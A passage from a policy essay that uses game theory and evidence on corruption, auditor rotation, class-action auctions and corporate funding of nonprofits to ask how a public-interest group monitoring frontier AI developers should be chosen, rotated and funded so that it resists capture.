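In the model, this changes the group's payoffs. Suppose the group values mutual cooperation at 4 instead of 6, because cooperation allows development to continue, and still values mutual hostility at 5. It now prefers permanent hostility to permanent cooperation, so it won't leave an honest developer alone for the sake of future cooperation. The developer then has no reason to comply unless judges throw out the group's lawsuits.

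Ayres and Braithwaite mention environmental groups that believe no economic benefit can justify the extinction of a species. Such a group could enforce a law that forbids killing the species, because it would want the firm to do what the law requires. A group that wants to stop AI development could likewise be excellent at enforcing a ban on training above a certain size. But it would be a poor choice under the Illinois law, which lets developers continue if they publish a safety framework and follow it.

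Wanting a halt shouldn't automatically disqualify a group. Its leaders could campaign for a ban and still enforce the existing law fairly, just as a union can want higher wages and still honor its current contract. The selector could ask the group to state in advance what a developer would have to do to be left alone. If the group's only answer is to stop training models, it wants to enforce a different law from the existing one.

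Commitment also has no common scale across harms. According to *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, companies and nongovernmental organisations agreed early on that frontier AI needed guardrails, but they disagreed about which risks to guard against. The groups most committed on child safety, on jobs and on biological weapons would probably be three different organisations. A selector who chose the most committed group overall would be deciding which harm mattered most, perhaps without noticing.

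Some of this problem remains even if the law covers only catastrophic harm. A group that mainly feared the theft of a dangerous model might want very few people to have access to it, while one that mainly feared losing control of the model might want many outside researchers to test it. Both groups could be sincere and incorruptible and still make conflicting demands of the developer.

The selector should therefore settle which harm the statute covers before comparing commitment. After that, commitment works better as a minimum requirement than as a ranking. Once a group has shown that it will give up money and keep going after a defeat, more devotion adds little protection against capture and may make it zealous. Among groups that meet the minimum, the best choice is the one that most reliably tells an honest developer from a cheating one, even if another group has sacrificed more.

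## Rotating the seat among groups

A selector who can't tell which of several good groups is best could let them take turns. For example, a group that feared biological weapons and a group that feared losing control of a model could each hold the seat for a few years. The developer would then have less time to befriend either group.

Ayres and Braithwaite designed tripartism to prevent capture "by means other than rotation of personnel". They expected the regulator, firm and group to keep dealing with each other until capture or corruption became a problem. They were following Axelrod, who advised reformers to promote cooperation by making the future matter more. Anyone who wants to rotate the group therefore has to rely on evidence from other jobs, mainly those of public officials and financial auditors.

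### How long a group has to stay

Under tit-for-tat, a firm cooperates because the group would punish it later if it didn't. That threat is weaker if the group may have rotated out of the seat by then.

Axelrod calculated how much future payoffs have to matter for cooperation to last. The discount parameter is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next round. Two tit-for-tat players keep cooperating if this parameter is greater than both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S).

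The first fraction applies to a firm that starts cheating and never stops. With the payoffs from the capture example (8, 6, 5 and 0), it gains 2 in the first round and then loses 1 in every later round, because it gets 5 instead of 6. The fraction is 2/3, so the firm does better by cooperating if the parameter is above that. The second fraction applies to a firm that cheats once and then makes amends. It gains 2 but loses 6 in the next round, when it cooperates while the group punishes it. This fraction is 1/3, so a firm patient enough to meet the first condition also meets the second.

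The parameter combines how much a player values later payoffs with how likely another round is. Rotation makes another round less likely. If the parameter is 0.95 with a permanent group, it falls to 0.95(1 − *q*) when the seat changes hands with probability *q* after each round. It stays above 0.667 only if *q* is below about 0.30, so groups must keep the seat for more than about 3.4 rounds on average.

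The average stay needed depends on the payoffs, which are invented. In Scholz's pollution example both fractions are one half, so an average stay of 2.1 rounds would be long enough.

Rotation also gives the group a reason to attack an honest firm in its last round. It gets 8 for attacking and 6 for leaving the firm alone, and it won't be there when the firm retaliates. Rotation is therefore safer with groups that give the firm's interests enough weight to leave an honest firm alone even in a single encounter.

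The calculation assumes that nobody knows when the change will come. If everyone knows the date, a firm facing a tit-for-tat group does best to cooperate until the last round and then cheat. With terms of four rounds, it would cheat a quarter of the time. A group that expects this may attack first, and a firm that expects the attack may cheat a round earlier. In theory, this reasoning repeats until neither side cooperates in any round.

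### What the next group inherits

These limits are much looser if the new group can read the old group's files and sue over what it finds. If successors take up their predecessors' disputes half the time, the average stay can fall to 1.7 rounds. If they do so more than about 70 percent of the time, the seat could change hands every round and the firm would still do better by cooperating.

The firm needs some protection too. If it spends three months building a better test under an agreement with one group, and the next group demands the old test as well, it will be less willing to make such a deal again. Binding each group to its predecessor's written agreements would prevent this.

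But a captured group could use the same rule to bind its successors to a bad agreement just before it left. The selector could reduce this risk by making an agreement carry over only if the outgoing group recorded its reasons and evidence, and by letting the new group reopen it if the developer had withheld information. Passing on the records is much less risky than passing on the agreements, and it should also make the outgoing group more careful, because a rival will soon read about everything it allowed.

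### Whether rotation prevents corrupt deals

Rotation makes the firm pay to capture each new group, but this alone may not protect the public. In the capture example, each group costs 1.2 to capture, and a firm in a cooperative relationship gains 2 in each round that it cheats unpunished. If the firm had already captured the regulator permanently, it could buy a new group every round and still gain 0.8 each time. Rotation would therefore have to work by making corrupt deals harder to strike.

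A laboratory experiment suggests that rotation can reduce corruption. In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive on rotating staff in posts at risk of corruption. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) tested the idea in Bonn, mostly on students. Half the participants played firms and half officials, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. In each of 30 rounds, a firm could offer an official up to 9 talers, the experiment's currency. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount, but both players ran a 0.3 percent risk of losing everything they had earned and dropping out.

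The official then chose between two options. The honest option gave her and the firm 36 talers each. The harmful option gave the firm 56 talers and her 30, and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session. A selfish official in a single round would always choose the honest option, so a firm that wanted the harmful one had to hope she would return a favor.

In an earlier experiment with Bernd Irlenbusch and Elke Renner, Abbink had kept the same pairs of firms and officials throughout. This time the computer re-matched them every round.

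| | Same pairs for 30 rounds | New pairs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Average bribe offered | 2.93 talers | 1.65 talers |
| Rounds with the harmful decision | 43.3% | 14.3% |
| Extra amount a firm offered after a harmful decision, compared with after an honest one | 3.43 talers | 1.20 talers |

Rotation cut the average bribe by 44 percent and harmful decisions by 67 percent. Officials turned down bribes about as often as before, but firms offered less, and officials were less likely to do what the firm wanted after an offer.

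In later experiments, rotation reduced corrupt behaviour by officials more consistently than it reduced bribe offers by firms. Špalek (2020) studied officials who had committed themselves to returning bribes. Rotation reduced how often they accepted bribes and made harmful decisions, but just as many firms offered them. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, players from both countries who took a stranger's bribe were less likely to do anything in return. The German players acting as firms seem to have expected this, since they offered strangers smaller and less frequent bribes.

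### How far this applies to public-interest groups

Abbink's players were anonymous, so a firm couldn't tell whether it had met an official before. A developer would know which group held the seat, and if the selector published the order, it would know which group came next. It could start befriending that group years in advance. If only four groups took turns, the developer would also meet each of them again, so they would be long-term partners rather than strangers.

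The experiment also could not show whether rotation harms honest cooperation, because a firm and an official could help each other only at everyone else's expense. Less trust between the two therefore benefited the others. The last row of the table shows that rotation weakened the habit of rewarding favors. Honest regulation depends on a similar habit. For example, a developer that reports a flaw early hopes the group will treat it fairly in return.

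It's hard to say how much rotation would reduce honest cooperation. Abbink reviews experiments in which people decide how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In one, groups of strangers paid in more than groups that stayed together, though that result came from a single independent set of strangers. Another found no difference, and several later ones found that groups that stayed together paid in more. Changing partners probably reduces cooperation somewhat, but perhaps by less than Axelrod's conditions suggest.

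Abbink's results are also mildly reassuring about fixed terms. His permanent pairs knew that the game would end after 30 rounds, so in theory they should never have cooperated corruptly. Yet officials chose the harmful option in more than two-fifths of the rounds. Honest partners might similarly keep cooperating for most of a fixed term.

Abbink points out that the experiment can't measure the drawbacks of rotation. The officials in it could do their job perfectly from the first round, whereas real officials have to learn a new post each time they move. Real officials also need broader training, which tends to raise their pay.

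Financial auditing is a closer comparison, because auditors depend on the company for information and can become too friendly with it. American law makes the lead partner on a listed company's audit step down after five years, but lets the audit firm stay. European Union law makes listed companies, banks and insurers change the firm itself, normally after ten years, although member states can allow longer. A new audit firm is most likely to miss something while it is still learning how the company works. A new partner at the same firm can rely on colleagues who already know the company.

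The loss of knowledge would probably be worse for a public-interest group than for an audit firm. A new audit firm applies the same accounting standards as the old one, but frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and can change their tests from one model to the next.

Rotation might help less with public-interest groups than with auditors. An auditor earns fees from the company it audits, which gives it a financial reason to keep the company happy. A public-interest group that took no money from the developer wouldn't have that reason, but it might still want to keep the seat, much as METR wanted companies to keep inviting investigators. A group with a legal right to information and a single, nonrenewable term would have less reason to hold back.

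### Terms for a frontier AI seat

For a frontier developer, a round could be a model release, an annual audit, or the summary of internal risks that Illinois developers will normally send the state every three months. The table below uses the payoffs 8, 6, 5 and 0, and Scholz's assumption that a dollar next year is worth 80 cents today, which gives a discount parameter of about 0.95 over three months. The release intervals are illustrative.

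| Time between rounds | What a round might be | Shortest average stay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | A release by a fast developer | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | An Illinois risk summary | 10 months |
| 6 months | A release by a slower developer | 2 years |
| 12 months | An Illinois audit | 6 years |

The required stay rises faster than the time between rounds, because punishment a year away deters a firm less than punishment three months away. A group that only reviewed annual audits would need to stay six years to deter the developer as much as a group that dealt with it every three months and stayed ten months.

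Ten months would still be much too short. Even a well-prepared new group would need time to hire technical staff, pass security checks and learn how the developer tests its models. If that took six months, which is a guess, it would take up most of a ten-month term but only a sixth of a three-year term.

These learning periods are dangerous because if a fair-minded group misjudges the developer more than one time in nine, the developer profits more from cheating than from honesty. The minimum term should therefore be based on how long a group takes to learn. Axelrod's conditions matter mainly when the group and developer rarely deal with each other.

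Rapid change in AI reduces this drawback somewhat, since even a group that mastered last year's tests has to learn this year's. The main loss when an experienced group leaves would be its knowledge of the developer, such as which managers give straight answers and how the developer has interpreted vague promises in its safety framework.

Developers also choose when to release their models. If a strict group's term ended in June and a lenient group's began in July, a developer with a doubtful test result could wait a few weeks. Competition might make waiting expensive, but a short delay would often be cheaper than a lawsuit. The selector could prevent this by drawing lots for the next group shortly before each handover. Every group in the draw would need staff and security checks in advance, and somebody would have to pay for groups that might never serve.

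There may not be enough good groups for a long rotation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. It recommends that lead auditors own no shares in the company they audit and that everyone else involved in an audit disclose theirs. A similar rule for public-interest groups would be sensible, but it would further shrink the pool of eligible groups. If only one group can do the job well, rotation would regularly replace it with a worse one.

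### Fixed terms, staggered terms and new representatives

The selector could replace the whole group at once, have two groups whose terms end at different times, or keep one group and rotate the people who represent it.

| Arrangement | What stays after a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term for one group | Only what the old group hands over | The developer knows when the last round is and then faces a beginner |
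| Staggered terms for two groups | One experienced group | It needs two seats, and the experienced group may teach the new one to be lenient |
| New representatives from the same group | The group's files, staff and agreements | It does little if the group's leaders have sided with the developer |

Staggered terms protect best against capture if enough good groups exist. Two groups could serve at a time, each for six years, with one replaced every three years. After the first three years, the developer would always face at least one group with three years' experience. It would have to capture both groups and the regulator, though having two groups also makes it more likely that one will attack an honest developer.

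Rotating a group's representatives has much smaller drawbacks than rotating the seat among groups. It breaks up personal friendships and gives representatives who have grown tired of conflict a natural time to leave. It also leaves the group with informed critics, because former representatives, like those in Braithwaite's consumer federation, know what to look for in their successors' reports.

For frontier AI, a selector with one strong candidate should probably keep that group and change its representative about every three years. If there are several strong candidates but the law allows only one seat, the selector could rotate the seat among them and have each new group work alongside the outgoing one for the last six months of the outgoing group's term. The new group would do most of its learning before it took over, and there would be no final period in which only the departing group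 was watching the developer. The selector would have to pay two groups for those six months, and would still need the power to remove a captured group before its term ended.

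## Choosing by competition, votes or vouchers

Rotation removes a group on schedule, whether it is good or bad. Under competition, a good group could keep the seat until a rival made a better case for holding it. Ayres and Braithwaite hope that the threat of replacement will lead a group to resist the firm, even if no rival ever takes its place.

### How the threat of a rival is supposed to work

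This hope rests on the theory of contestable markets, which the economist William Baumol and his co-authors developed. The theory holds only if new sellers can enter easily.

Suppose only one airline flies between two cities, at a cost of $100 a passenger. If it charges $150, a rival with a spare plane can offer the trip for $130 and take its customers. The airline knows this, so it keeps its fare close to $100 and the rival stays away. But suppose the rival first has to spend $1 million on advertising and airport gates that it can't resell. The airline could cut its fare to $100 on the day the rival arrives, and the rival would lose its $1 million. A rival that expects this never enters, so the airline goes on charging $150.

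Ayres and Braithwaite knew that few real markets are contestable. The economists Elizabeth Bailey and John Panzar suggested in 1981 that American airline routes were contestable, but studies, including one by Ayres, found that they weren't.

A lenient public-interest group is like an incumbent airline that charges high prices, and a group that wants to replace it faces the same problem as the rival airline. The rival group might spend a year hiring technical staff and learning how a developer tests its models. Meanwhile the incumbent, which had been overlooking breaches, could turn strict for a few months until the selector decided to keep it. The rival would have wasted its money and probably wouldn't try again. A selector can make this tactic less useful by judging the incumbent's whole term instead of its last few months.

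A challenger inside the group has a much easier time because, if she wins, she inherits its staff, files and security checks. Ayres and Braithwaite expect such challenges to be rare, and describe "extended periods of peaceful apathy punctuated by infrequent ringing of alarm bells". They also think removing a corrupt leader matters mainly because the public shame makes selling out unthinkable to most of her successors, and less because it frightens them. But shame depends on people finding out, and an ordinary member of a group that monitors a frontier developer may see very little.

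The best example of outsiders holding insiders accountable is still Braithwaite's consumer federation, which declined seats on many standards committees but asked for their drafts and minutes. It didn't have the resources to join them all, so it trusted the Standards Association of Australia to warn it when a committee took up product safety or another issue that mattered to consumers. Ayres and Braithwaite say this trust was realistic because, if the association had failed to warn it, the federation would probably have found out later and caused political trouble. They don't report whether watching the committees from outside improved their standards.

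The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI because a developer's private agreement with a regulator about how to test a model may never become public. A product standard eventually does, and anyone can then see whether it permits a dangerous toaster. An AI developer therefore has less to fear from leaving an outsider uninformed.

### Who would make the choice

Besides choice by the state or a council of groups, Ayres and Braithwaite mention in a note that citizens could choose the public-interest group through elections or vouchers.

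| Procedure | Who decides | On what evidence | How a firm could influence the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice by the regulator | Agency officials | Applications, past work and any trial review | Persuade officials to prefer a lenient group |
| Choice by a council | Delegates from the member groups | What they know of each other's conduct | Help friendly groups join, and win over delegates |
| Party platforms | Voters, then the winning party | Promises made in an election campaign | Donate to parties and lobby the people who write the platforms |
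| Vouchers | Individual citizens | Reputation and advertising | Advertise for a friendly group, or start one |

#### The regulator

The agency would announce the vacancy, check which applicants were eligible, compare them and appoint one. This is quick, and the officials may already have seen the candidates at work. But the agency would be choosing the group meant to watch it. A firm that has already captured the agency may get an easily captured group appointed with no extra effort.

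Even an honest agency may prefer a group that causes it less trouble. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that political leaders have a reason to choose well, because favoring the group with the most public support is generally good politics. Their argument is convincing only on subjects that voters follow, and more so for an elected minister than for an agency official.

#### A council of groups

Groups with an interest in the statute would each send a delegate to a council. The candidates would present their records, and the delegates would vote. The delegates might know that a candidate had broken a promise or exaggerated a result, while a civil servant reading applications would probably miss it.

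The result depends heavily on who can join the council that votes. Suppose a council has eleven delegates and four of them favor a lenient group. The developer needs to win over two more for a majority. If three new groups friendly to the developer then join with one delegate each, the lenient group has seven of fourteen votes and needs only one more.

Weighting votes by membership could stop tiny groups from packing the council, but a large union might then decide every vote alone, and research nonprofits without members would have no say. A better protection is to start with only the groups that existed before the legislature created the seat, and to let newer groups vote after a few years. Delegates may still support their friends, or agree to take turns regardless of merit.

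#### Party platforms

The philosopher Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers wanted every citizen's view to count equally in deciding which groups get a semi-official role. In *Secondary Associations and Democratic Governance* (1992), they consider how organisations such as unions could help to solve rather than cause the problem of faction, in which small groups bend policy to suit themselves.

As Ayres and Braithwaite describe the proposal, each party would state in its election platform which groups it would recognise as representing labor, consumers or the environment, and on what conditions. The winning party would then carry out its promise. Elections would therefore decide which groups are recognised, the criteria for selecting them and the rules for holding them accountable.

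People vote for a whole platform, so someone who likes a party's tax policy also gets its choice of AI watchdog, which she may never have heard of. If only one voter in fifty cares about the watchdog, a party can, with little risk, accept a developer's suggestion of which group to choose, and the developer can make the same suggestion to every party. Replacing a bad group might also take until the next election, and by then a developer could have released a dozen models.

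Elections are more useful for setting the rules the group must meet than for choosing the group itself. Voters can form a view on whether the group must have voting members or refuse money from developers without reading a safety report. A legislature could debate those questions and write the answers into the statute.

#### Vouchers

The political scientist Philippe Schmitter proposed giving every citizen vouchers that direct public money to the groups the citizen names. Ayres and Braithwaite point out that the state could also give official status to the groups that receive the most vouchers. A citizen could then support a party for its tax policy and a different group for its work on AI.

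If only first choices count, two strict groups could split the vote and let a lenient group win. For example, a lenient group with 45 percent of the vouchers would beat strict groups with 28 and 27 percent, although 55 percent of the people who used their vouchers wanted a strict group. A developer could cause this by encouraging a second strict group to compete. Letting citizens rank the groups would solve the problem.

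Advertising would be effective if few people used their vouchers. If a million people use them and a strict group wins by five percentage points, a developer would have to change the minds of about 25,000 people to reverse the result. At $20 each, this would cost $500,000, or 0.1 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that the Illinois law covers. The $20 is a guess, but a developer could afford even ten times as much.

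A small panel of citizens would have more time to study the candidates. A list of democratic reforms from the Council of Europe includes a lottery for people who vote. After hearing proposals for about a month, the winners would direct parts of the public budget to government programmes or nonprofit associations. A similar panel could question groups that wanted the seat. But the plan also calls for publicising the winners' names. That would show a developer whom to lobby, so a panel choosing the public-interest group should stay anonymous until it has decided.

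Vouchers could also help new groups enter. A European University Institute (EUI) proposal for European elections would let citizens give vouchers to political parties, and any vouchers for "none of the above" would support new parties. The same rule for watchdogs would let people who distrusted all the existing groups fund a new one.

Vouchers measure public confidence, but the public can't judge confidential work. A group with a famous leader could easily beat one that had quietly persuaded a developer to fix a dangerous model. Any public vote should therefore be limited to groups that have passed a test of competence.

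### When American judges held auctions

Some American judges have tried using competition to choose the lead lawyers in class actions for money, a job that resembles the public-interest group's seat. Thousands of people may depend on lawyers they didn't hire and hardly watch, and who take their fee from the fund they win for everyone. Traditionally, the lawyers agreed among themselves who would lead the case, or the judge decided. In the 1990s, some judges started asking lawyers to bid by stating what fees and expenses they would require.

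The judges hoped the auctions would reduce fees. Many people believed that class-action lawyers received 25 to 33 percent of the money however little work they did. The Third Circuit Task Force, which the chief judge of the federal appeals court in Philadelphia had set up to examine the auctions, considered this belief often distorted (*Final Report*, 2002). *Auctioning the Role of Class Counsel in Class Action Cases* (Hooper and Leary, 2001), written for the task force, describes in detail how judges ran the auctions and evaluated the bids.

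Clients can end up with less money when their lawyers charge a lower fee. Suppose another $1 million of legal work would add $6 million to the fund. Lawyers who get 25 percent of the fund would earn $1.5 million from the extra work, so they do it. Lawyers who won an auction by asking for 10 percent would earn only $600,000, so they settle early. If the fund would be under $30 million without the extra work, the clients lose more from the early settlement than they save on the fee, and they may never know that more money was available.

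Lewis Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, tried to avoid this in a price-fixing case against Christie's and Sotheby's. He explained his method to the task force in *Statement of Honorable Lewis A. Kaplan* (2001). Each law firm named a sum that would go entirely to the clients, and the winner would receive a quarter of anything above it. The winning firm named $405 million and earned about $27 million when the case settled for $512 million. The design rewarded lawyers for winning more, but it needed bidders who could estimate what the case was worth.

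In *Comments for the Task Force on Selection of Class Counsel*, law professor Samuel Issacharoff (2001) told the task force that selection should above all align the lawyers' incentives with the interests of the absent clients, and warned that auctions could make this harder. In 2001 the appeals court heard a case in which a judge had auctioned the lead role in a fraud suit against the Cendant Corporation. The court approved the $3.2 billion settlement but held that the auction was a mistake. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act normally leaves the choice of lawyer to the lead plaintiff, subject to the judge's approval. Gray (2002) recounts the case in *An economic analysis of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, but nevertheless defends auctions as efficient and finds that judges were using them more.

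The Third Circuit task force opposed auctions. Bashman (2001), in *Third Circuit Task Force Properly Condemns Use of Auctions*, wrote that he believed in free markets and had expected to disagree profoundly with its draft report, but he endorsed its conclusion.

For a regulatory seat, bidding on price would be worse still. The lowest bid might come from a group that planned to do very little, and the people it was supposed to protect would have no settlement to compare with others. Kaplan's solution would also be hard to apply, because no sum of money measures how much safer a group has made an AI model. Paying for each proven violation would reward a zealous group for suing over trivial ones. Groups should compete on how well they analyse the same closed cases, and the selector should fix the budget in advance.

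The Third Circuit Task Force also observed that when public-interest groups bring class actions, usually over civil rights, they rarely compete to lead them. This is a problem for contestability, because people who share a principle are more likely to help with a case than to compete for it. The Task Force relied on court decisions and anecdotes from judges and lawyers, but its observation fits how small movements tend to work. Even if real power attracts rivals, as Ayres and Braithwaite predict, groups that share donors, friends and a cause might still hesitate to accuse each other of selling out.

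### When regulators appointed the consumer representatives

American state insurance commissioners, who work together through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, have long appointed outsiders to speak for consumers. According to ThinkAdvisor's *LTCI Watch* (2015), the association picks these representatives mostly from groups that call themselves consumer advocates. It pays the expenses of those who need help, while others decline the money, some of them to stay independent of the regulators.

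The representatives take part in the association's proceedings, but the programme doesn't give them the power to enforce insurance law. In 2009 one of them, Birnbaum, complained that there were only a handful of consumer representatives, most of them volunteers. He put the association's annual budget for consumer participation at $120,000, less than one industry lobbyist's salary (PropertyCasualty360, *Consumer Rep Complains He's Outgunned by Insurers*, 2009). He also claimed that more than a thousand industry representatives, many of them former insurance regulators, worked on the association's meetings (PropertyCasualty360, *A Seat at the Table*, 2010).

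Birnbaum was arguing for more support, so his numbers deserve some caution. But Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor who was also a representative, said much the same. Most representatives had other jobs and couldn't spend much time pressing their case between meetings, while the insurers' lobbyists could do so all year.

Schwarcz later studied such arrangements in *Preventing Capture Through Consumer Empowerment Programs*. He had worked inside the system, so he knew it unusually well but was not fully neutral. His chapter draws on research suggesting that regulators can be captured simply because they hear mostly from one side. An industry can also capture an agency by overwhelming it with information. A frontier developer could do this without hiding anything, by handing over 50,000 pages of test results a week before a decision.

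Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, list consumer programmes like these among the defences against capture that regulators already use. They also think research on preventing capture is at an early stage, so their list is more useful for choosing which defences to test than for judging which ones work.

The insurance commissioners appointed at least some people who would criticise them, since Birnbaum made his complaint at the association's own national meeting. Insurance Journal's *Consumer Advisors See Pros and Cons to Internet* (2009) reports that they also appointed someone from the Coalition Against Insurance Fraud, a group with industry support. Honest customers and insurers both lose from fraud, so he could sincerely speak for consumers on that subject, but he would have been a strange choice to complain about insurers that refused valid claims. One such appointment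 among several does little damage, but it would matter a great deal if only one group held the seat.

#### The dismissals of 2018

A regulator that appoints its critics can also dismiss them. In June 2018 Mick Mulvaney, acting director of the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, dismissed all 25 members of its Consumer Advisory Board. Several had publicly criticised him earlier that week. The bureau said it wanted a smaller, cheaper board with new members.

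The law required the bureau to have the board, but the director controlled most of the appointments. A legal guarantee that a seat exists therefore does little to protect the person who holds it. Ayres and Braithwaite want rivals to be able to replace a guardian who is captured, but a captured selector could use the same process to remove a guardian who resists capture.

If the competition is to be real, the regulator should therefore not choose the group that watches it. For frontier AI, the best of the four selectors is probably a council of groups, with the eligibility rules set in the statute. The council can still choose badly, but a developer that has won over the agency would have to win over the council too.

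### What a credible challenger would need in frontier AI

Few groups could take over monitoring a frontier developer at short notice. METR needed three skilled people and about $400,000 of computing for six days' work on the Hugging Face incident. At that rate, the insurance commissioners' entire consumer budget for 2009 would have paid for less than two days of computing.

Developers also influence which groups become qualified. Groups learn to examine unreleased models mainly by examining them, which at present usually requires a developer's invitation. If the selector prefers the most experienced group, it will choose from candidates largely determined by developers. Giving every candidate the same past case to examine, with the same tools and computing allowance, would help groups that developers had never invited.

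A selector could create a rival by paying a second group to follow the work closely enough to take over, without negotiating or suing in the meantime. In the capture example, a firm in a hostile relationship stops profiting from capture if an honest rival has more than a one-in-five chance of taking the seat in time. The rival has to notice that the current group has been captured, persuade the selector to replace it, and be ready to take over. If each step has a 60 percent chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the overall chance is about 22 percent, which is just enough. If the firm has time to buy newcomers too, the overall chance has to exceed one in three, so each step needs about a 70 percent chance.

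One weak step makes the others much less effective. Even a rival that always noticed capture and was always ready to take over would provide little protection if the selector acted on only one complaint in ten.

| What the standby group needs | Why |
|---|---|
| The agreements, minutes and test reports that the current group sees | It can't notice a bad deal that it never hears about |
| Four or five technical staff who have passed security checks | Starting from nothing might take six months, or three releases by a fast developer |
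| A legal right to test models, and computing to do it | The developer could otherwise delay until the release was over |
| Money set aside for a lawsuit | A group that can't afford to sue is no threat on its first day |
| The right to demand a prompt review by someone other than the regulator | A captured regulator would ignore the complaint |
| Pay that doesn't depend on winning the seat | It might otherwise disband after a few quiet years |

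A standby group might cost around $2 million a year: $1 million for four staff, $400,000 for computing and $600,000 for a legal reserve. These are rough guesses, and one group could probably cover several developers. Developers should have no say over the group's budget, because they would have a strong incentive to cut it if the group was becoming well prepared.

Sharing the files with another group makes leaks more likely. To reduce that risk, the standby group could read them on the developer's premises, as auditors in Illinois may have to, or see only a random quarter of them. A sample would still worry a group that had something to hide, as long as neither that group nor the developer could choose the files.

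The standby group would have an incentive to exaggerate, since it can win the seat by accusing the current group. The current group might respond by attacking a cooperating developer to prove it is tough. The reviewer should therefore check each accusation against the files and replace a standby group that repeatedly makes baseless ones.

The firm could try to capture the standby group as well. If that costs as much as capturing a second group with standing, the added cost makes capture unprofitable in the example, even for a firm in a hostile relationship. But unlike a second group with standing, a standby group can't sue an honest developer unless it first persuades the reviewer to give it the seat.

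## Capture through money, and how to fund the group

The standby group might cost $2 million a year, and the group in the seat would need at least as much. *Drain the Swamp to Save the Swamp* (Doole and Stephens, 2025) lists support for public-interest advocacy among the remedies for capture of environmental regulators, because companies can concentrate their resources while the public's are scattered. But whoever funds the group can also weaken it, and a developer can do that without bribing anyone.

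### How a grant can change a group

Suppose ten nonprofits with four staff each watch a developer, and five are sympathetic to it. The developer then pays for four more staff at each of those five. Nobody has changed their mind, but the sympathetic groups now employ 40 of the 60 people who do this work. They publish more, and a selector who looks for experience will probably prefer them.

Money can also lead a group to censor itself. A director may leave a harsh paragraph out of a report because the developer's grant pays two of her colleagues, even though the developer never asked her to. Outsiders can't see the omitted paragraph, and the director may sincerely believe it was weak.

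The pressure is greatest when the group needs its grant renewed. Suppose the developer gives it $300,000 a year and decides each year whether to continue. If the group values a dollar next year at 80 cents today, as Scholz assumed for firms, the future grants it hopes for are worth $1.2 million. The group risks losing that money whenever it sues the developer, even though the developer has made no threat.

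In the model of capture, self-censorship and dependence raise a group's capture weight. Selection changes which groups get heard without changing any group's weight. Selection is harder to detect because each group can truthfully say that the money never changed its opinion.

### Company donations and comments to regulators

The largest body of evidence on corporate gifts comes from American rulemaking. Before a federal agency finishes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider public comments. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (*Hall of Mirrors*, 2021) collected 981,232 comments from 2003 to 2016 that appeared to come from organisations. They matched these with tax records of grants by large companies' foundations to see whether nonprofits commented differently after receiving a company's money.

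A drug company and a patient group often comment on the same rules because both care about drugs. So the researchers compared each company-nonprofit pair with the same pair in other years. In the year after a donation, the nonprofit was 76 percent more likely to comment on a rule the company also commented on. If the two would normally both comment on one rule in a hundred, they would now both comment on nearly two.

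The nonprofit's comments also resembled the company's more closely in the year after a donation. The researchers checked that the two weren't using similar words to argue opposite positions. When one of the company's recent grantees also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment than to other companies' comments, and the agency was more likely to cite the company by name.

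These grants weren't random, so their timing doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's position. Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Some nonprofits may sell their comments, or a company may find a nonprofit that already agrees with it about a coming rule and give that nonprofit enough money to comment. The second would require companies to target their gifts very precisely, because the comments became more alike even within a narrow set of issues, but the study can't rule it out.

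For a regulator, the second explanation is only somewhat better than the first. If five nonprofits support a company and the regulator doesn't know that the company funded three of them, it will overestimate the company's independent support. Comments from nonprofits with financial ties to companies are common. For every five comments from companies on rules the government classed as significant, agencies received three from nonprofits with financial ties to a company commenting on the same rule.

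Individual cases show more clearly how the pressure works, though they are known only because someone exposed them:

- Florida Power and Light gave $225,000 to the Florida conference of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The conference then sent the state's utility regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying material. Its director later said it had been clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities.
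- Peabody Coal stopped funding the NAACP's St. Louis branch after the branch criticised coal to the Environmental Protection Agency. According to the NAACP, the company explained that "We only give money to our friends".
- GLAAD, a gay rights organisation, endorsed AT&T's plan to buy T-Mobile without telling the regulator that AT&T funded it. When this became public, GLAAD's president and six board members resigned.

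The Florida case comes close to an outright purchase. The St. Louis case shows how a company can punish one group and warn others at the same time. The GLAAD resignations show contestable guardianship working, but they depended on people finding out who had paid.

This kind of influence can be cheap. A leaked Mobil Foundation document lists the benefits that the oil company expected from its grants in 1994. The foundation gave $15,000 to the Academy of Natural Sciences, noting that the academy could challenge the Environmental Protection Agency behind the scenes. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated. That amount is two and a half times what the companies' political action committees contributed each year.

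Both studies probably miss some of the influence, because they rely on records of gifts from company foundations. *Hall of Mirrors* couldn't trace gifts that companies or their executives made directly, and a company with something to hide would have good reason to give that way.

### Drug companies and patient groups

Patient groups show how common industry money can become. *Conflicts of Interest for Patient-Advocacy Organizations* (McCoy, Carniol and colleagues, 2017) examined the tax records, annual reports and websites of 104 American groups with revenue of at least $7.5 million a year. Of these, 91 named their donors, and 86 (83 percent of all 104) reported money from drug, device or biotechnology companies.

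The amounts they received were much harder to find. Only 5 percent of the groups published exact amounts, and 10 percent explained how they used individual donations. Many gave ranges, some as vague as "more than $1 million". Of the 59 groups that published any amounts, at least 23 received $1 million or more a year from industry.

Smaller groups also take industry money, but usually less of it. A survey led by bioethicist Susannah Rose found "generally modest" amounts, according to Cleveland Clinic (2017), where she worked. MDedge's *Two-thirds of patient advocacy groups receive industry funding* reports that her team wrote to 439 leaders of patient groups and 289 replied. Two-thirds of the groups had industry money, and 12 percent of those got more than half their revenue from it. *Patient organizations involvement in healthcare*, a review of research from several countries, likewise found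 that most groups didn't depend on industry but that a few in Britain depended on it heavily. This variation matters when selecting a group.

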